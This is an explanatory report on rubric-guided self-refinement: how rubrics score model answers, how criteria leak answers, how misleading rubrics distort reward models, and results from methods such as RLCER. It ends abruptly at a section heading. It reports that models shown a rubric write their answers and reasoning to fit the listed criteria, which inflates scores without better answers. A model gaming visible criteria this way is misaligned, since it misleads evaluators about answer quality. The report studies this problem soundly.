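# Rubric-guided self-refinement at test time: does giving a model explicit criteria improve its reasoning, and does the gain last through training?

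## What rubric-guided self-refinement is

Rubric-guided self-refinement is a way to improve a language model's answers by showing it a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to the question. The model either receives the rubric with the question and writes one answer, or writes a draft and then revises it using the rubric. The rubric is only text in the prompt, so the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, don't change. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's unspoken sense of quality into standards that other examiners can apply. Researchers adopted rubrics to grade language models, then to compute rewards for training them, and also to guide the model that writes the answer.

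One simple example is the integral of x·e^(x²) from x = 0 to x = 2. The usual solution substitutes u = x², so x dx becomes du/2 and the limits become 0 and 4. This gives half the integral of e^u from 0 to 4, which is (e⁴ − 1)/2, or about 26.80. A rubric for this question might contain four criteria, each weighted by importance.

| Criterion | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the final value as (e⁴ − 1)/2 | Factual | 5 |
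| Substitutes u = x² and replaces x dx with du/2 | Process | 2 |
| Changes the limits of integration to 0 and 4 | Process | 2 |
| Uses e^u as the antiderivative of e^u | Process | 1 |

A factual criterion checks a final fact or result, here the value of the integral. A process criterion checks a step of the reasoning, such as the substitution. The distinction comes from *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had OpenAI's o3 model write three to ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, for each of about 10,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects. About 72 percent of the criteria concerned process, close to the three-to-one mix in the table. The paper is slightly inconsistent about intermediate results. Its main text counts a correct sub-answer as factual, while its instructions to o3 put intermediate results under process. In this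 report, a factual criterion always concerns a final result.

All four criteria have yes-or-no answers. Chen and colleagues call such criteria atomic. They distinguish them from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and holistic rubrics, which give one overall score.

### Scoring an answer

The judge is a model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Bi and colleagues use Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It receives the question, the answer and one criterion, with an instruction to ignore everything else about the answer, and returns 1 or 0. This takes one call per criterion. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, save calls by putting the whole rubric into one call and collecting all the verdicts together. With either method, the judge makes mistakes. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite work in which judges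 favored answers from their own model family even on objective criteria, and other work in which the order of the criteria changed the scores.

The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

R = Σ w·s / Σ w

Here w is the weight of a criterion, s is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and both sums run over the whole rubric. Suppose a model makes the substitution correctly but leaves the limits at 0 and 2, and so arrives at (e² − 1)/2, about 3.19. This answer meets the criteria on the substitution and the antiderivative, and fails those on the limits and the final value:

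R = (5·0 + 2·1 + 2·0 + 1·1) / (5 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 3/10 = 0.30

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and explains its parts. The weights make factual correctness count more than secondary matters such as style. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length.

Some papers score answers differently, and the differences are large enough to matter when comparing results. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the weights. The flawed answer would score 50 percent on its plain measure, for meeting two of the four criteria, and zero on its strict measure, which gives credit only to answers that meet every criterion. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) deducts points for specified errors and divides the result by the total positive points available. If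 the calculus rubric had a fifth item worth −3 for integrating over the old limits, the flawed answer would fall from 0.30 to 0.

The formula can also be unfair to a good answer. A student might notice that the derivative of e^(x²) is 2x·e^(x²), write down e^(x²)/2 as the antiderivative, and reach (e⁴ − 1)/2 without introducing u. A judge that applied the criteria literally would fail this correct answer on all three process criteria and score it 0.50. When Bi and colleagues use rubrics as training rewards, they deal with this problem by giving full marks to any answer that meets all the factual criteria. Process criteria then count only as partial credit for answers that fail a factual criterion.

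### Three ways of using the criteria

The simplest procedure is to put the question and all four criteria in one prompt and have the model answer once. Bi and colleagues add the words "Keep in mind the following criteria", followed by the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues end their prompt by telling the model to satisfy the criteria without referring to them directly. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a second model writes the rubrics for medical questions and may get them wrong, so the prompt presents the rubric as reference material and tells the answering model to ignore any item that conflicts with evidence-based practice. The prompt also tells the model to draft its normal answer first and then skim the rubric as a check, but the model produces only one reply, so any drafting has to happen in its reasoning beforehand.

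If the criteria for the calculus question are in the prompt, the model reads the warning about the limits before it attempts the problem. It also reads the value (e⁴ − 1)/2. This is called answer leakage, because the criteria contain part or all of the correct answer.

In revision against the whole rubric, the model first answers the question with no help. It then gets back its draft, which ends in (e² − 1)/2, with all four criteria and a request to improve it. The model is not told which criteria the draft fails, so it has to compare the draft with the rubric, find that the limits are wrong, and recompute the final value. Lee and colleagues ran this procedure on two models for five turns, including the one that produced the draft. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from mathematics to law, with about ten checklist items per problem.

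OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* suggests a shorter version of this procedure to developers. They can tell the model to score its draft internally against a rubric of five to seven items and to revise once if any item falls short. Either the model or the developer can write the rubric. If the model writes it, the same model also judges and revises the draft, and the user sees only the final reply.

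In revision against the failed criteria, a judge grades the draft, and the model then gets the question, the draft and only the criteria that the draft did not meet. For the calculus draft, those are the final value and the limits. Bi and colleagues use this procedure during training. They pick the best of seven answers to a question, and if it fails any criteria, the model rewrites it to satisfy those criteria. Lee and colleagues repeat the cycle of grading and revising for up to five turns.

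Anthropic offers a similar method as a feature for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a developer writes a rubric for a task such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and a separate grader checks the agent's work against it. The grader runs in its own context window so that the agent's choices do not influence the grading. It reports which criteria the work met and which it failed, and the agent tries again, for three rounds by default and twenty at most.

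Researchers have used the word "self-refinement" for all three procedures.

| Procedure | What the model has in view when it writes its last answer | Answers written | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the prompt | The question and all four criteria | One | Self-refinement (Bi and colleagues), scaffolding (Zhou and colleagues), guidance (*EvoRubrics*) |
| Revision against the whole rubric | The question, the draft and all four criteria | Two or more | Self-refinement (Lee and colleagues) |
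| Revision against the failed criteria | The question, the draft, and the criteria on the final value and the limits | Two or more | Self-refinement (Bi and colleagues), guided refinement (Lee and colleagues) |

The word "refinement" doesn't fit well when the criteria are in the prompt, because there is no draft to refine. The distinction matters because the procedures give the model different amounts of help. Both kinds of revision give the model a second attempt, which might improve an answer even without a rubric. Revision against failed criteria also gives it the judge's verdicts. Even if the first criterion were reworded to hide the value, seeing it on the list of failures would still show the model that (e² − 1)/2 is wrong, which a student isn't told during an exam. A gain from one procedure is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both have the same name.

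### Test time, training and checkpoints

These procedures can all run at test time, when people use the model after training. Their effect lasts only as long as the rubric is in the prompt. If the next integral comes without a rubric, the model is as likely as before to leave the limits unchanged.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers to training questions, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. On the calculus question, (e⁴ − 1)/2 gets 1 and everything else gets 0, including the answer with the mistake in the limits. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is a special case of the rubric score, with a single criterion of weight 1.

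Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. If two of eight answers to the calculus question are correct, the mean outcome reward is 0.25. The correct answers score 0.75 above the mean and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. The original version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, but Bi and colleagues leave out this step. Because GRPO uses the group's own mean, it doesn't require training a second model to predict the expected reward.

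Comparing the answers in a group gives no training signal when they all earn the same reward. *RePO* (2025) links this problem especially to questions that are too easy or too hard for the model. For example, if eight answers all get an integral wrong, the model learns nothing from them under an outcome reward, even if some made the right substitution. A rubric that gives credit for the substitution would give those answers higher scores than the rest.

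A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step of training. Bi and colleagues trained for 400 steps and saved a checkpoint every 40, so weaker and stronger versions of one model can be tested on the same questions, with and without criteria. The rubric gain at a checkpoint is the model's score with criteria minus its score without them.

Suppose the rubric raises the calculus answer's score from 0.30 to 1.00. The gain of 0.70 would be the same whether the model found its mistake with the limits or only strung the four criteria together into something that looks like a solution. A stronger model changes the limits without being told to, so the criteria should add less, yet Bi and colleagues found that the gain held steady from checkpoint to checkpoint. Does the gain reflect better reasoning, and does it last as the model improves?

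## Writing the criteria and checking what they give away

A rubric's effect on a model's answer depends partly on what its writer knew. A writer who has the correct answer can produce criteria that catch almost any mistake, but those criteria may also reveal the answer to the model. This is less likely when the writer has only the question, but the writer may then ask for the wrong things.

### Who writes the criteria

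Experts can write the criteria by hand. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each of 1,147 tasks. They saw only the instruction, not the two answers that a judge would later compare. Two annotators worked on each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, dropping items that were subjective or not essential. With these rubrics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked the answer that people preferred in 82.9 percent of cases, compared with 54.6 percent when it wrote its own rubric and 51.5 percent with no rubric. Across seven judge models, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with self-written ones. The tasks were deliberately hard, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions.

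One task shows what the models' rubrics missed. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so it favors an answer that made up a rate of 3 percent.

*RubricRAG* (2026) supports *RubricBench* with similar evidence from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with human-written rubrics. It found that models captured the general intent of the human criteria but missed the detailed clinical ones. Criteria that leave out the difficult points are easier to meet. This may explain why the average score of 22 models on *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, rose by 17.9 points when AI-generated rubrics replaced human-curated ones. Yet 18 of the 22 models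 moved by at most one place in the ranking. Model-written rubrics may therefore be good enough to rank models while overstating the quality of their answers.

The experts' advantage is less clear when the criteria guide a writer instead of a judge. *Writer-R1* (2026) gave six models criteria written by humans or by models as feedback on their own drafts. DeepSeek-V3.1's revised texts scored 0.855 with criteria written by Kimi-K2 and 0.824 with human criteria, but human criteria worked best for LongCat-Flash-Chat. A critic model assigned these scores, and it may have the same preferences as the models that wrote the criteria.

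The main argument against expert rubrics is that they take too much work to write. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, accept that expert rubrics carry authority, but argue that nobody can write enough of them by hand for large and varied training sets. In most work on reasoning, a strong model therefore derives the criteria from the question and a reference answer, which is a worked solution that someone has already checked. This takes little human effort, and the criteria are based on a solution that is probably correct.

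But the rubric may describe that one solution instead of what any correct answer needs, and so penalize a student who integrates x·e^(x²) without introducing u. Some rubric-writing prompts include instructions meant to prevent this, though the model may not follow them. *Rubricon* (2026) makes the expert answer optional, and its prompt presents it as one example of a good response, with a note that other correct responses should still pass. *RubricHub* (2026) instructs the model to treat the reference answer as "authoritative context, not content to be copied".

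A model can also write the criteria from the question alone, which helps because people usually have no reference answer when they bring a new question to a model. However, the rubric can contain only what the model knows. A model that would forget to change the limits of an integral may well forget to include that step in the rubric. Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics generated by five methods with their human-written ones. The methods recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some could be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out.

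According to Mei and colleagues, rubrics written from a prompt alone tend to cover surface qualities such as clarity and coherence. The researchers therefore have a model first search for facts and common errors over several rounds, then turn what it finds into criteria. The model in training can also propose its own criteria.

### The prompt behind Bi and colleagues' rubrics

Bi and colleagues chose to generate rubrics with a reference answer. They had o3 write a full solution to each question and discarded solutions with a wrong final answer. They then had o3 write the rubric from the question, the solution and, as a separate input, the correct final result.

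The instructions for writing the rubric require three to ten items that do not overlap. Each item is one sentence that begins with "Factual Criteria" or "Process Criteria" and has a weight from 1 to 5. If a question has several independent final results, each gets its own factual criterion. Process criteria cover necessary intermediate results, equations, definitions and theorems. The instructions forbid vague items such as "demonstrates understanding".

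The prompt includes four example criteria. Two are factual, and both contain the answer. One reads "States the correct final value of the integral as π/2", and the other identifies mitochondria as the place where cells with a nucleus produce ATP. Of the two process criteria, one requires the substitution u = x² with adjusted limits, and the other requires using Newton's second law to set up an equation of motion.

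Including the answer in a criterion makes sense for grading. Bi and colleagues want every item to be clear enough for a non-expert to apply, and their judge sees no reference answer. With π/2 in the criterion, the judge only has to compare two expressions, whereas a criterion that only required "the correct value" would force it to solve the integral itself. But the same wording reveals the answer to the answering model when it reads the rubric. Bi and colleagues describe no step that removes the answers before the rubric goes into that model's prompt.

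The full set contains 13,809 factual criteria (27.8 percent) and 35,926 process criteria (72.2 percent), or about 1.3 factual and 3.4 process criteria for each of the 10,574 questions. Every question has a checkable final answer, so if o3 followed its instructions, nearly every rubric contains that answer at least once. Dropping the factual criteria would not remove all of the leakage, because the process criteria can contain intermediate results one short step from the final answer.

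### How much a criterion reveals

Ordering criteria by how much they reveal is more useful than relying on the division into factual and process criteria. The table orders them from least to most revealing for a question that asks for the exact value of the earlier example, the integral of x·e^(x²) from 0 to 2.

| What the criterion contains | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| A general standard | Justifies each step of the calculation | Nothing specific to this integral |
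| A requirement of the task | Gives an exact value, not a decimal approximation | Nothing that is not already in the question |
| A method to use | Substitutes u = x² | How to start |
| An intermediate result | Reduces the problem to half the integral of e^u from 0 to 4 | The outcome of the substitution, including the new limits |
| The final answer | Gives the final value as (e⁴ − 1)/2 | The answer |

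A general standard or a requirement of the task may still improve the answer by reminding the model of something it would have neglected. Requirements can also be implicit. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither. Inferring such requirements is part of the model's task, so a criterion that states them helps more than one that repeats the user's words.

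*PaperGym* (2026), which concerns research plans, describes a test for such cases. A judge model receives the question and the rubric, and decides whether a reader could infer each criterion directly from the question. The paper calls this "criterion leakage", which is the reverse of answer leakage, where a criterion gives away the answer. An inferable criterion usually tells the answering model little. The test suits mathematics less well, since the final answer also follows from the question, and a strong judge might mark a criterion that states the answer as inferable.

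Naming the method in a criterion matters when finding the method is the hard part of the problem. Many calculus students can carry out a substitution but have trouble finding the right one. If the rubric supplies it, a correct answer shows that they can calculate, but not that they would have found the substitution themselves. The intermediate result in the table gives away even more, because it leaves only the integral of e^u to evaluate.

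The last two criteria therefore need redacting before the model sees them, which means replacing the specific result with a description of what has to be right.

| Original, for the judge | Redacted, for the answering model |
|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to half the integral of e^u from 0 to 4 | Rewrites the whole integral, including its limits, in the new variable |
| Gives the final value as (e⁴ − 1)/2 | Gives the correct final value in exact form |

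The judge still gets the original criteria because it needs the results to grade. The redacted final-answer criterion gives the model no information beyond the question. The redacted intermediate-result criterion still suggests a method and draws attention to the limits, which is where the flawed answer in the earlier example went wrong. A stricter redaction would be "Carries out any change of variable correctly", which doesn't reveal that the solution needs one.

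Redacting criteria one at a time can miss leaks that come from several criteria together. None of the three process criteria in the original rubric for this integral states the answer, but a model that reads all three only has to subtract e⁰ from e⁴ and halve the result. The number of criteria can also leak information. Bi and colleagues' rule is to write one factual criterion per independent result, so two factual criteria for "find all real solutions" would reveal that there are two solutions, even with both values removed. A single criterion that requires all real solutions avoids this.

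### Searching for leaked answers

The simplest automatic check is to search the rubric for the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how well one model can use another's reasoning, does this for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers. It looks for the correct integer as a separate number in the text. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where the same answer can take many forms, a judge model looks for the first passage that states the answer in full. For the puzzles, another check records which cells of the solution grid the text has already revealed.

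A rubric would need all of these checks. A search for "(e⁴ − 1)/2" would miss "half of e⁴ minus one", and a search for the answer 4 would flag every harmless 4 in the rubric. Partial leaks also matter, because a rubric can reveal most of a solution without stating the final result.

Guidance can help a model while giving away very little of the answer. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, trained a small model to write hints for a larger one on hard mathematics problems. Before training, a typical hint from the small model for a probability question was to draw a tree diagram of the possible outcomes. The researchers chose test problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. In another 128 attempts without hints, it solved 19.0 percent of them at least once, and with hints from the trained model it solved 39.2 percent.

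Only 0.44 percent of the hints contained the correct answer, and 3 percent of the problems had any such hint. Even if the model solved all of those problems only because of the leaked answers, leakage would explain about 3 of the 20 points. This result supports using criteria that name a method but no result. The support is indirect because the model received hints, not grading criteria, and the check covered final answers but not intermediate results.

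### Checking the quality of a checklist

A rubric can be bad even if it leaks nothing. Lee and colleagues checked for this most thoroughly in their benchmark. Some of their exam problems came with grading criteria from the institution that set them. For the rest, they had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a checklist from the problem and its reference answer, then revised the result by hand.

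They then had GPT-4.1 grade each reference answer on every checklist item, and removed the 1.1 percent of items that the reference answers failed. This test catches criteria that contradict the known solution, but it is easy to pass because models had written most of the items from those same solutions. It also can't show whether an item would fail a correct answer that used a different method.

The second check used people. Six experts with doctorates examined 854 items from 100 problems and judged 821 of them, or 96.1 percent, to be appropriate for grading. The rate varied by field:

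| Field | Items judged appropriate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 of 95 | 100% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 160 of 161 | 99.4% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 161 of 162 | 99.4% |
| Computer science and AI | 323 of 344 | 93.9% |
| Engineering | 82 of 92 | 89.1% |

These five fields account for all 854 items, so the sample contained nothing from law, which makes up 14 percent of the benchmark.

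Neither check detects answer leakage. An item that states the final answer passes the first check perfectly, because the reference answer contains it, and an expert can reasonably call it appropriate for grading. The prompt for writing the checklists warns against merely asking whether some part of the reference answer appears in the response. Still, one ecology problem asks which three of eight descriptions of animal and plant mimicry are correct, and an item on its checklist lists them as "1, 4, and 8".

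The checklist for a statistics problem in the same benchmark gives away less. The problem asks whether each of six statements about random variables is true or false, and the checklist only requires the response to identify each value correctly. Later items refer to statements "claimed to be" true or false, which doesn't reveal the answers, but they do reveal methods, including a specific auxiliary sequence from the reference proof. Revealing such details is harmless in grading, which is what Lee and colleagues wrote the checklists for, but it becomes a problem when they show the same checklists to a model that is revising its answer.

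### Rubrics that mislead

Bad criteria can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) studied this in *C2*, using reward models that choose the better of two answers. Reward models assess answers so that other models can learn from the assessments. The researchers tested two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Tulu 3 and Qwen3, on pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. They first had each model write rubrics and measured how much each rubric changed the probability that the reward model gave to the better answer. Most rubrics barely changed it.

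To find out whether the reward models were ignoring the rubrics or the rubrics were poor, they generated five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 rate each rubric from 1 to 5. They then took 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad rubric (1 or 2).

| Rubric | Accuracy of Tulu 3 | Accuracy of Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
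| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

So the reward models did use the rubrics, and the result depended heavily on rubric quality. This is partly because of how quality was measured, since GPT-5 rated the rubrics on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one. The models that wrote the rubrics had also seen both answers. One rubric for a number-theory problem checks that the answer is 72 and not, for instance, 120, and these are the values the two candidate answers gave. A rubric can therefore state the final answer even when its writer has no reference answer, and the stated answer will be wrong if the writer picks the wrong candidate.

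Kawabata and Sugawara train the reward model to reject misleading rubrics. They generate 16 rubrics for each pair and check how each one changes the judgment. Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 60 percent without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80 percent counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 30 percent counts as misleading, because the model now picks the wrong answer. One that lowers it to 55 percent is neither, since the judgment is weaker but still correct.

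The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair become training data. The model that writes rubrics learns to prefer the helpful one, and the reward model learns to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before it judges. If it chooses "misleading", the system discards the rubric and judges the pair again without one.

This made the judgments much more stable. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10 to 90 percent, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3 reward model fell from 73 to 52 percent, while the trained version fell only from 76 to 70. The trained version of the weaker Tulu 3 model did slightly worse than the ordinary one when most rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful ones. The method also generates more than twice as much text per judgment.

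Models that answer questions are rarely allowed to ignore a bad criterion. The medical prompt in *EvoRubrics* lets the model ignore criteria that conflict with good practice, but Bi and colleagues instruct the model to revise its answer until it "fully satisfies all items". If an item is wrong, the model has to make its answer worse to comply.

Training the rubric writer reduced most kinds of error, but not all. In a blind comparison of 80 rubrics from Qwen3 before training and 80 after, the share that relied only on vague criteria fell from 33.8 to 5.0 percent, and the share without any error rose from 35.0 to 52.5 percent. But the share with requirements that went beyond the question rose from 12.5 to 18.8 percent. Kawabata and Sugawara think that the training, which rewards criteria for separating good answers from bad ones, also encourages the model to add such requirements.

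## Giving the criteria before the model answers

When the model writes only one answer, any improvement has to come from the text of the prompt, so its details matter.

### The prompt

Rezaei and colleagues used the following prompt for questions in medicine and science. The right-hand column shows it filled in for the earlier calculus question.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Evaluate the integral of x·e^(x²) from 0 to 2 |
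| Heading | "Hidden evaluation criteria that a good response should satisfy" |
| Numbered criteria | 1. Gives the final value as (e⁴ − 1)/2; 2. Substitutes u = x² and replaces x dx with du/2; and so on |
| Request | Understand the criteria, then give "your own thorough response" |
| Restriction | "Address the criteria naturally without explicitly referencing them" |

For comparison, the same model answers with only the question in its prompt. The prompt with the criteria also includes an instruction to answer thoroughly, so the two prompts differ in more than the criteria.

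The prompt leaves out the criteria's weights. In one of the medical rubrics, the weights range from 3 to 10, so the model can't tell that one criterion counts three times as much as another. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels instead of numbers. Each criterion is either a hard rule, which the answer must obey, or a principle, which describes good quality.

The restriction on mentioning the criteria keeps them out of the answer, where they would distract someone asking about a disease. But some models still write their answers to fit the criteria, and the restriction has little effect on the reasoning they write before they reply. Rezaei and colleagues searched 4,000 medical reasoning traces from each of two such models for phrases like "rubric" or "criterion 2". They found them in 70 percent of one model's traces and 73 percent of the other's, compared with less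 than 1 percent when the prompt contained no rubric. In one trace, about a form of muscle weakness linked to an overactive thyroid, the model worked through all 30 criteria in order and wrote a reminder to include an exact phrase from one of them.

Developers also have to decide how many criteria to include. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' criteria from the HealthBench benchmark into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the evidence in the conversation. They then compared a prompt containing all 29 criteria with one containing only those that a model had rated as relevant to the question. The table shows the results for three OpenAI models not trained on these criteria. Scores run from 0 to 1. CSEDB is a separate medical benchmark, originally in Chinese.

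| Test | Criteria in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, health data tasks | All 29 | 0.328 | 0.391 | 0.486 |
| | Relevant ones | 0.445 | 0.509 | 0.597 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | All 29 | 0.136 | 0.291 | 0.397 |
| | Relevant ones | 0.198 | 0.368 | 0.429 |
| CSEDB | All 29 | 0.244 | 0.445 | 0.491 |
| | Relevant ones | 0.388 | 0.615 | 0.568 |

Selecting criteria helped in all nine comparisons. One of the 29 criteria, for example, concerns the layout of clinical notes and is just a distraction when the user wants a diagnosis.

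Even when all the criteria are relevant to the question, a shorter list may work better. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing tasks and, early in training, showed it some of the criteria that its earlier answers had missed. Showing five worked better than showing one, ten or all of them. They suggest that a single criterion may reflect a mistake by the judge, while a long list adds overlapping or competing demands.

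Which five criteria they chose also mattered. In science, they multiplied each criterion's weight by the number of answers that had missed it, and used the five criteria with the highest scores. The trained model averaged 63.1 on two science tests, compared with 60.5 when they chose the five criteria with the highest weights and 59.5 when they chose at random. The model took these tests without any criteria in its prompt, so the results show which criteria are best for training, and these might not be the best ones to show a model while it answers a question. Zhou and colleagues instead vary how much of the rubric they show across attempts at the same question, and gradually reduce the amount during training.

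### Rubric scores with and without the criteria

Rezaei and colleagues report the largest gains. They tested four Qwen models on 4,000 medical and 4,000 science questions. Each model answered every question once with the full rubric in the prompt and once without it. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, and scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Medical, without | Medical, with | Gain | Science, without | Science, with | Gain |
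|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 44 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 45 | 38.0 | 73.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 46 | 47.1 | 82.5 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 43 | 51.5 | 83.6 | 32 |

The strongest model gains about as many points from the rubric as the weakest, although it starts more than 20 points higher. Because scores can't exceed 100, that gain is a larger share of the points it had been missing. On medical questions, the weakest model gained 60 percent of its missing points and the strongest gained 84 percent. On science questions, the shares were 45 and 66 percent. Stronger models may therefore be better at following a rubric, even though they need it less. The comparison covers four separate models from two generations, so it doesn't show what happens to one model during training.

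These gains are partly circular, because the judge graded each answer on the same list that the model had seen. One of the medical questions asks which disease results from a long-term lack of vitamin B1. The answer is beriberi. The rubric has 23 criteria, and these are the six with the highest weights, slightly shortened:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that beriberi is the disease | 10 |
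| States that the disease is beriberi and that vitamin B1 is also called thiamine | 10 |
| Explains that wet beriberi affects the heart and circulation, and dry beriberi the nerves | 9 |
| Advises the reader to seek immediate medical attention | 9 |
| Names a risk factor other than poor diet or alcoholism | 9 |
| Lists at least four symptoms of each type, each as a separate bullet point | 9 |

Suppose a model replies that the disease is beriberi and that vitamin B1 is also called thiamine. This fully answers the question but scores only 20 out of 56, or 0.36, on these six criteria. A model that has seen the list can easily score 1.00. The list gives away the name of the disease, but the short answer already named it correctly, so the remaining 0.64 comes from requirements that nobody could infer from the question. If the rubric asked for a proverb at the end of every answer, showing the rubric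 to the model would raise the score in the same way.

Some of the gain may still be real. The warning to see a doctor could matter a great deal to someone with symptoms, and the two types of beriberi are worth explaining. But these improvements raise the score in the same way as the bullet points do. To find out whether the answers got better, researchers have to grade them on something the model hasn't seen.

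Yang and colleagues put the relevant general criteria in the prompt, but the judge grades the answer on criteria that physicians wrote for that particular question. Scores still rose for GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. On HealthBench, the two sets of criteria are only partly independent, because the general ones summarize other physician-written criteria from the same benchmark. The improvement on CSEDB is more convincing, since other people wrote its criteria for different tasks.

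### Counting correct answers instead

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because an answer is right or wrong whatever the rubric contains. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed RLCER, a method in which one model both solves problems and writes criteria for judging the reasoning in its solutions. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

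To write criteria, the model reads a problem and one attempt at it, but not the correct answer. It writes 5 to 15 criteria about things like planning, checking for errors and staying focused. Each is worth up to 5 points, and criteria that describe flaws carry negative points. When the researchers first tried this with a stronger model, it wrote only criteria that the attempt already met. They therefore required criteria on which the attempt would score below the midpoint of the scale.

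One problem is to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 that, like 2013, consist of four consecutive digits in any order. The answer is 149. One attempt got 131 because, for the digits 0 to 3 and 1 to 4, it counted only the years that begin with 2. One of the generated criteria deducts points for listing cases by hand instead of counting permutations systematically, which identifies the attempt's weakness without revealing the answer.

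#### Which criteria count

A criterion may sound sensible and still have nothing to do with getting the right answer. Sheng and colleagues therefore have the model solve each problem eight times, and a second model checks which attempts meet each criterion. A criterion counts as valid if it passes two tests:

- The correlation between meeting the criterion and answering correctly is above 0.2.
- Some attempts meet the criterion and others don't.

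Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct. If three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion is valid. If three correct and three wrong attempts meet it, the correlation is 0 and the criterion is dropped. The correlation is undefined when all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, so the rule can't work in those cases.

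With only eight attempts, useless criteria can also pass by luck. If four attempts are correct and four meet a criterion at random, the criterion has a 24 percent chance of passing. These errors should partly cancel out over thousands of problems, but any one criterion may still be invalid. Even a real correlation doesn't show that meeting the criterion causes correct answers. Clear reasoning, for example, may be easier on attempts that are already going well.

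For its solutions, the model receives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for meeting the valid criteria. A wrong answer that meets all the valid criteria therefore gets 0, less than any correct answer. For its criteria, the model receives a reward equal to the share that are valid, plus a reward for using the right format.

#### What happened in training

The model learned to write criteria that were more closely connected to correct answers. The average correlation between meeting a criterion and answering correctly rose during training, but it stayed flat when the researchers removed the reward for valid criteria. The criteria also became harder to meet over time with this reward and easier without it.

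The effect on accuracy was smaller. The table compares RLCER with training on the outcome reward alone. The first three tests are mathematics competitions, and the others contain difficult questions from science, engineering and medicine. Each figure is the average percentage correct over 16 attempts per question.

| Test | 4B, outcome reward | 4B, RLCER | 8B, outcome reward | 8B, RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
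| AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.2 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.8 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.5 | 31.6 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.9 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 50.3 |

The average improvement is 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so even the 2.7-point gain on AIME 2024 is less than one extra problem.

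In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained the model only on how well its reasoning met the criteria. Accuracy on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 still rose, whereas with random rewards it didn't improve and dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. They conclude that the criteria provide a useful signal even without outcome rewards. But the method uses the correct answers to decide which criteria are valid, so the training still depended on those answers.

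#### The criteria as hints

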